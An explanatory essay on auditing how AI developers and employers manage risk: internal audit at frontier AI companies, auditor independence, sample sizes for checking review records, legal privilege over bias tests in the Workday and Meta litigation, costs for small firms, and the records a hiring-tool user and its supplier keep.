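An internal audit team works inside an organisation but reports to the board, so the managers it checks do not control its findings. Such teams are standard in banks, listed companies and public bodies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how frontier developers could use one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a reason to set up such a team, because companies that sign it must make someone responsible for providing assurance that they adequately manage the most serious risks.

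The proposal covers three levels. At the model level, auditors check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. In the surrounding system, they check access controls, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they check who decides on a release and what those people know.

Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, but auditors who do only these can miss what engineers are doing. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had not fixed known flaws in its software.

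An appendix lists evidence for each phase of a model's life, with an example of how to test it. The table condenses that list.

| Phase | Evidence | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework; full board minutes; limits on acceptable risk | Looks for documented cases in which the framework halted or materially altered a decision; looks for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns; compares releases with the limits |
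| Data | Records of where data came from; privacy assessments; filtering logs | Traces a worrying output back to its source; checks that the company met deletion requests on time |
| Development | Saved versions of the model; change logs; bias tests | Confirms that the version tested for safety is the version released; looks for unauthorised changes |
| Before release | Full reports of attempts to make the model misbehave; tests for dangerous abilities | Checks that repairs deal with the cause and not just the testers' exact prompts; checks that testers tried hard enough |
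| After release | Usage and security logs; incident reports | Studies attacks that the company blocked; checks that incidents led to changes |

Looking for a decision that was halted or changed is the most demanding of these tests, because the auditor may find none. A company can produce a safety framework on request, but it can't produce an example of a release it held back if it never held one back. The auditor can also search the board minutes for the opposite case, a release that went ahead while a member's objection was still open, but only if the minutes are unredacted.

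Comparing the tested version with the released one is easier and would suit the employer too. The software company could hash the prompt it tests and the prompt it installs, and an auditor could check in seconds whether the hashes match.

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the proposal with an invented risk register, in which an arrow beside each score shows whether the risk is rising or falling. Three of the five risks are rising and none is falling, as a reader might expect when models are improving quickly. Three of the five also have no date for their last assessment, an omission that an auditor should question in a real register.

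One of the hypothetical findings applies to almost any organisation. A company deletes conversations on its normal schedule, and the relevant ones are gone by the time investigators look into an incident. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days. No individual did anything wrong, so nobody would have noticed the problem without trying to use the records.

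To judge whether controls work, auditors need interviews, incident records and, for technical controls, logs, as well as policies and procedures. If a company withholds these, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

Organisations usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so there would be about three releases between audits. The proposal therefore adds a six-to-eight-week review after an unexpected event, and automatic checks of controls such as access and logging.

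Gomez and colleagues describe a design but have no results from a company that tried it. Existing commitments are modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* singles out the Abu Dhabi company G42 for promising independent internal audits, but the audits' stated purpose is to "verify compliance with our policy". Auditors could do that without asking whether the policy controls the risk.

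### Who does the checking

The three main kinds of auditor differ in what they can see and whom they need to please.

| | Internal auditor | Outside auditor paid by the organisation | Auditor appointed by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The board | The organisation | The regulator |
| Access | Usually the widest, and all year round | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law allows |
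| Main pressure | Career and colleagues | Winning the next contract | Little from the organisation; possibly politics or a small budget |
| Best at | Following a problem until someone fixes it | Specialist tests and comparison with other firms | Findings that the organisation would prefer to keep quiet |
| Main weakness | Outsiders may not believe the result | May soften bad findings | May not know the organisation or its technology well |

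An internal auditor shouldn't check a control that they recently helped to design. This is hard in AI, where the people who understand a safety test best are often those who wrote it. Gomez and colleagues suggest a waiting period before someone who moves from a technical team audits that team's work.

Outside auditors of frontier models have an extra reason to go easy on developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in most outside evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may not get access to the next model. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm.

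Brundage and colleagues also discuss changing who pays auditors. An insurer could pay, since it will have to cover the losses and so wants an accurate estimate of the risk, or a regulator could pay from a fund or a levy on the industry. They do not recommend any one of these options because there is little evidence on how well each works.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence available, but the researchers made several changes at once, including a bonus for accuracy in the second year. A regulator that paid auditors from a central fund but made none of the other changes might get a smaller improvement, or none.

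Regulators would also struggle to find enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. They propose four levels of assurance, of which the top two are not yet feasible. The lowest level involves limited checks that rely heavily on what the company provides, while audits at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company.

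Combining the first two kinds often makes sense. An internal head of audit can choose what to examine and follow up on the fixes, while outside specialists run the difficult tests. Gomez and colleagues think this gives frontier developers the best balance of independence, expertise and security, though someone has to make clear who is responsible for each finding. The employer could do the same on a small scale by having its internal auditor check the recruiters' records and hiring a statistician for the bias test.

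### How many records to check

The ranking tool passes about 8,000 of the year's 40,000 applications to recruiters. The employer's risk register requires a person to review a random 5% of the other 32,000, which should produce about 1,600 records a year. An auditor draws 25 of these at random and finds none missing.

Finding all 25 sampled records still leaves room for a large gap. If 10% of the records were missing, each draw would have a 90% chance of finding one in place, and the chance of finding all 25 would be 0.9 to the power 25, or about 7%. At the usual 95% confidence, the sample rules out only gaps above about 11%, so about 180 reviews could be missing.

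To rule out a gap of a given size, the auditor needs enough clean draws to bring that chance below 5%.

| Gap to rule out | Clean records needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A sample of 59 is almost as informative for 160,000 records as for 1,600, so a large organisation needs hardly more checks than a small one. An auditor who wants to allow for one missing record and still rule out a 5% gap has to draw 93. The auditor should choose the sample size at the start, because adding records only after a bad result makes the test easier to pass than it appears.

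GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) is a guide to auditing US federal agencies from the Government Accountability Office and the agencies' inspectors general. Under it, auditors consider how effective a control seems and how many deviations they expect before deciding how much to test. The current edition, GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), advises consulting a sampling specialist if the statistics become complex.

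The auditor should also sample from the list of applications that the software selected for review, and look for the record of each. A sample drawn from a folder of completed reviews would not reveal the reviews that recruiters skipped. To catch invented reviews, the auditor should start from the records and check that each one belongs to a real application.

A random sample can miss a problem that is confined to one place. Suppose the Kraków office should have made 40 of the 1,600 records and made none. A sample of 59 would miss all 40 about 22% of the time. The auditor can avoid this by drawing some records from every office and every month.

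Software could match all 1,600 records to the list in seconds, so there is little reason to sample them just to check that they exist. The auditor's time is better spent on whether the recruiters reviewed the applications carefully, which counting records cannot establish. A recruiter could open each application, answer emails for two minutes and click "agree", and every record would still be present, with a name, a time and a believable duration.

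To test the reviews, the employer could give 59 of the applications to a second recruiter, who doesn't see the first one's decision, and count how often the two disagree. It could also add to the queue 20 old applications that it knows the tool ranked wrongly, for example because the tool overlooked a Polish diploma. If recruiters spot 18 of them, the reviews are worth having. If they spot only five, the control doesn't work, even though the employer has 1,600 records of it.

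### When written risks end up in court

Many lawyers would object that an honest record helps the other side in a lawsuit. If the employer writes that its tool may rank older applicants lower and then takes three months to act, an applicant's lawyer will show that sentence to the court. Companies can respond by writing less, or by putting lawyers in charge so that the work falls under attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of a lawsuit.

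Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied this response among companies hit by cyberattacks. They held 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

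Lawyers also changed the reports that did get written. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Some lawyers toned down risk assessments that companies had commissioned before any attack, especially those with rows of red warnings, and one kept an alarming assessment permanently in draft.

Such editing damages the records that companies need most. Investigators said that mild incidents were more likely to be written up than disastrous ones, so a company's files could make its security look better than it was. Technical staff also lost a document they could have used to request money for repairs. Spoken advice was a poor substitute, partly because the people who heard it might leave.

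One of the lawyers worried that investigators would list nine improvements, the client would make three, and another attack would succeed through one of the six it had skipped. Some lawyers also thought security firms exaggerated problems to sell more services. Even so, most of the people interviewed thought assessing security before an attack was worth the legal risk.

That conclusion may not carry over fully to hiring tools. A security assessment rarely identifies the exact flaw a thief later uses, whereas a bias test measures almost exactly what an applicant has to prove. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews also can't show how common each practice is.

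Legal privilege can cover a company's bias tests, as a current lawsuit against the software company Workday shows. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He and other applicants accuse Workday's tools of discriminating by race, age and disability, and they asked for the company's bias tests. On 29 May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California refused the request, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The judge refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were run for legal advice, and the company had not sent the data to a regulator.

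Workday had mentioned its testing in a public fact sheet, but the judge held that this did not give up the privilege. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from the law firm Houston Harbaugh for people who defend employers, reports that a second judge let the ruling stand on 24 June. A software company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. A customer should treat such a statement as unsupported, however good the tests may be.

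Test results that a company keeps secret are also of little use as evidence of risk management. Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who relies on favourable results in court may have to hand over the data behind them. Routine compliance testing is harder to protect under legal privilege than testing that lawyers designed from the start. The employer's monthly checks would probably not be privileged, but the employer can show them to a court, a customer or a regulator.

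The employer can't leave the problem to its supplier either. The judge refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, and CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the customers own it under Workday's contract. Applicants who want the data may therefore have to get it from the employers.

Courts disagree about how far lawyers may go in changing research. In the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, a judge ordered Meta to hand over four documents about its research on teenagers. Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" findings while the company faced related lawsuits. The judge ruled that privilege did not protect the documents, because it does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The judge found only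 probable cause to believe that the lawyers' advice did this, and did not decide whether Meta had done wrong.

Three months later, a federal judge in California took the opposite view of certain Meta research documents, as Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. In July 2026 an appeals court in Washington declined to overturn the first order because it was not a "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026). That ruling falls well short of endorsing the order.

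The business side's concern is understandable, because some managers would avoid both the lawyer and the research if talking to a lawyer about a bad finding could expose it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supports Meta on this point, cites a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell".

Deleted text may still come to light, however, because comparing two versions of a document shows what changed. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal magistrate judge protected messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a set of slides, but ordered the company to produce additional versions of the slides. Another judge in the litigation said that lawyers "cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk",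 according to Daily Journal.

The employer can reduce its legal risk without hiding anything by recording facts and actions and leaving out speculation. "Ratio 0.60; tool paused 1 April" is safer than "I think we're breaking the law", and more useful to an auditor. If the employer rejects a recommendation, it should record why. A known risk with no recorded response does the most damage in court.

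Changing the law could help more. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting cyberattack investigations whether or not a lawyer directs them, and in return requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. A similar law for hiring tools might protect staff discussions about a fault but require companies to disclose selection rates. Companies would then have less reason to have lawyers direct their tests, and applicants would get the figures they need most.

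### The cost for small firms

A small firm could fairly object that it can't afford any of this. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan for a frontier developer includes three audits that together take 280 days of work. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because they can't manage even a basic audit.

A firm with 20 staff that uses a bought tool to rank 300 applicants a year needs far less. It might spend 18 hours a year: six on a short assessment, five on one-minute notes about its decisions, three on the supplier's documents and a list of faults, and four on two half-yearly checks. That is inconvenient but little reason to give up the tool.

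The firm should also skip checks that need more applicants than it has. Suppose 40 of its 300 applicants are over 50, and the tool passes 5 of them (12.5%) and 52 of the other 260 (20%). A gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The firm would learn more by reading ten rejected applications closely and asking the supplier for combined results from all its customers.

A small provider needs to keep more records, because hundreds of employers may rely on its tests. Keeping good records is then part of the cost of selling the product. If the provider can't afford to, the employers and their applicants bear a risk that nobody has measured.

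### Managing the record instead of the risk

People who know that someone will check a record may improve the record without improving the work it describes. If an employer starts to question reviews shorter than a minute, recruiters may simply leave each application open for a minute. The average review time would then rise, but recruiters would catch no more of the tool's mistakes.

This objection is right about almost any single measure. A dishonest employer could make one record pass every credibility test above, especially now that a language model can write 1,600 different, sensible reasons in a few minutes.

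An operational record is harder to fake when the checker uses several kinds of evidence and the organisation doesn't know which. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to protect those measures from gaming. For example, a recruiter who doesn't know which 20 applications contain planted mistakes has to read every application to catch them, so faking the review is more trouble than doing it properly.

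Planted mistakes test only the kinds of error the employer already knows about, so some of the problem will remain. The employer should change them every few months, and follow up complaints from applicants even when every internal record looks good.

### Two sets of records

The small firm that uses a bought ranking tool could keep six records, most of them on a single page.

| Record | What it contains | What makes it believable |
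|---|---|---|
| Tool entry | Name, version, purpose and owner | The owner can stop the tool |
| Short assessment | Main risks to the firm and to applicants; what the firm does about them | Two people score it separately and keep both scores |
| Decision notes | Who reviewed each rejection, when and why | The recruiter writes the note at the time |
| Supplier file | Contract, test results by group, notices of changes | Each test names the version and the number of people |
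| Faults and complaints | What went wrong, when, and what changed | It includes problems that the firm has not fixed |
| Half-yearly check | Ten rejected applications, read again | The reader doesn't do the recruiting |

The software company sells a high-risk system, so it needs a fuller set. Much of this overlaps with the technical documentation the AI Act will require.

| Record | What it contains | What makes it believable |
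|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Every past score, with the evidence for each reduction | Some risks have risen |
| Impact assessment | Affected groups, likely harms, and whom the company consulted | It shows what the company changed after listening to them |
| Test results | Results by group for every version, including failed tests | Someone outside the development team has repeated a sample |
| Change history | Each change to the model, data, prompt and settings, with its approver | The tested version matches the released one |
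| Logs | Inputs, outputs and versions, with a note of what they leave out | An outside witness holds proof that nobody has altered them |
| Known faults | When the company found each fault, told customers and fixed it | Dates match customers' own complaints |
| Release decisions | Approvals, objections, delays and cancelled releases | At least one release changed because of an assessment, or the company can explain why none did |
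| Monitoring and incidents | Results from customers, serious faults and the company's response | The company also records how many checks it missed |
| Audit reports | Scope, sample sizes, findings and overdue repairs | The auditor chose the sample and reported to the board |
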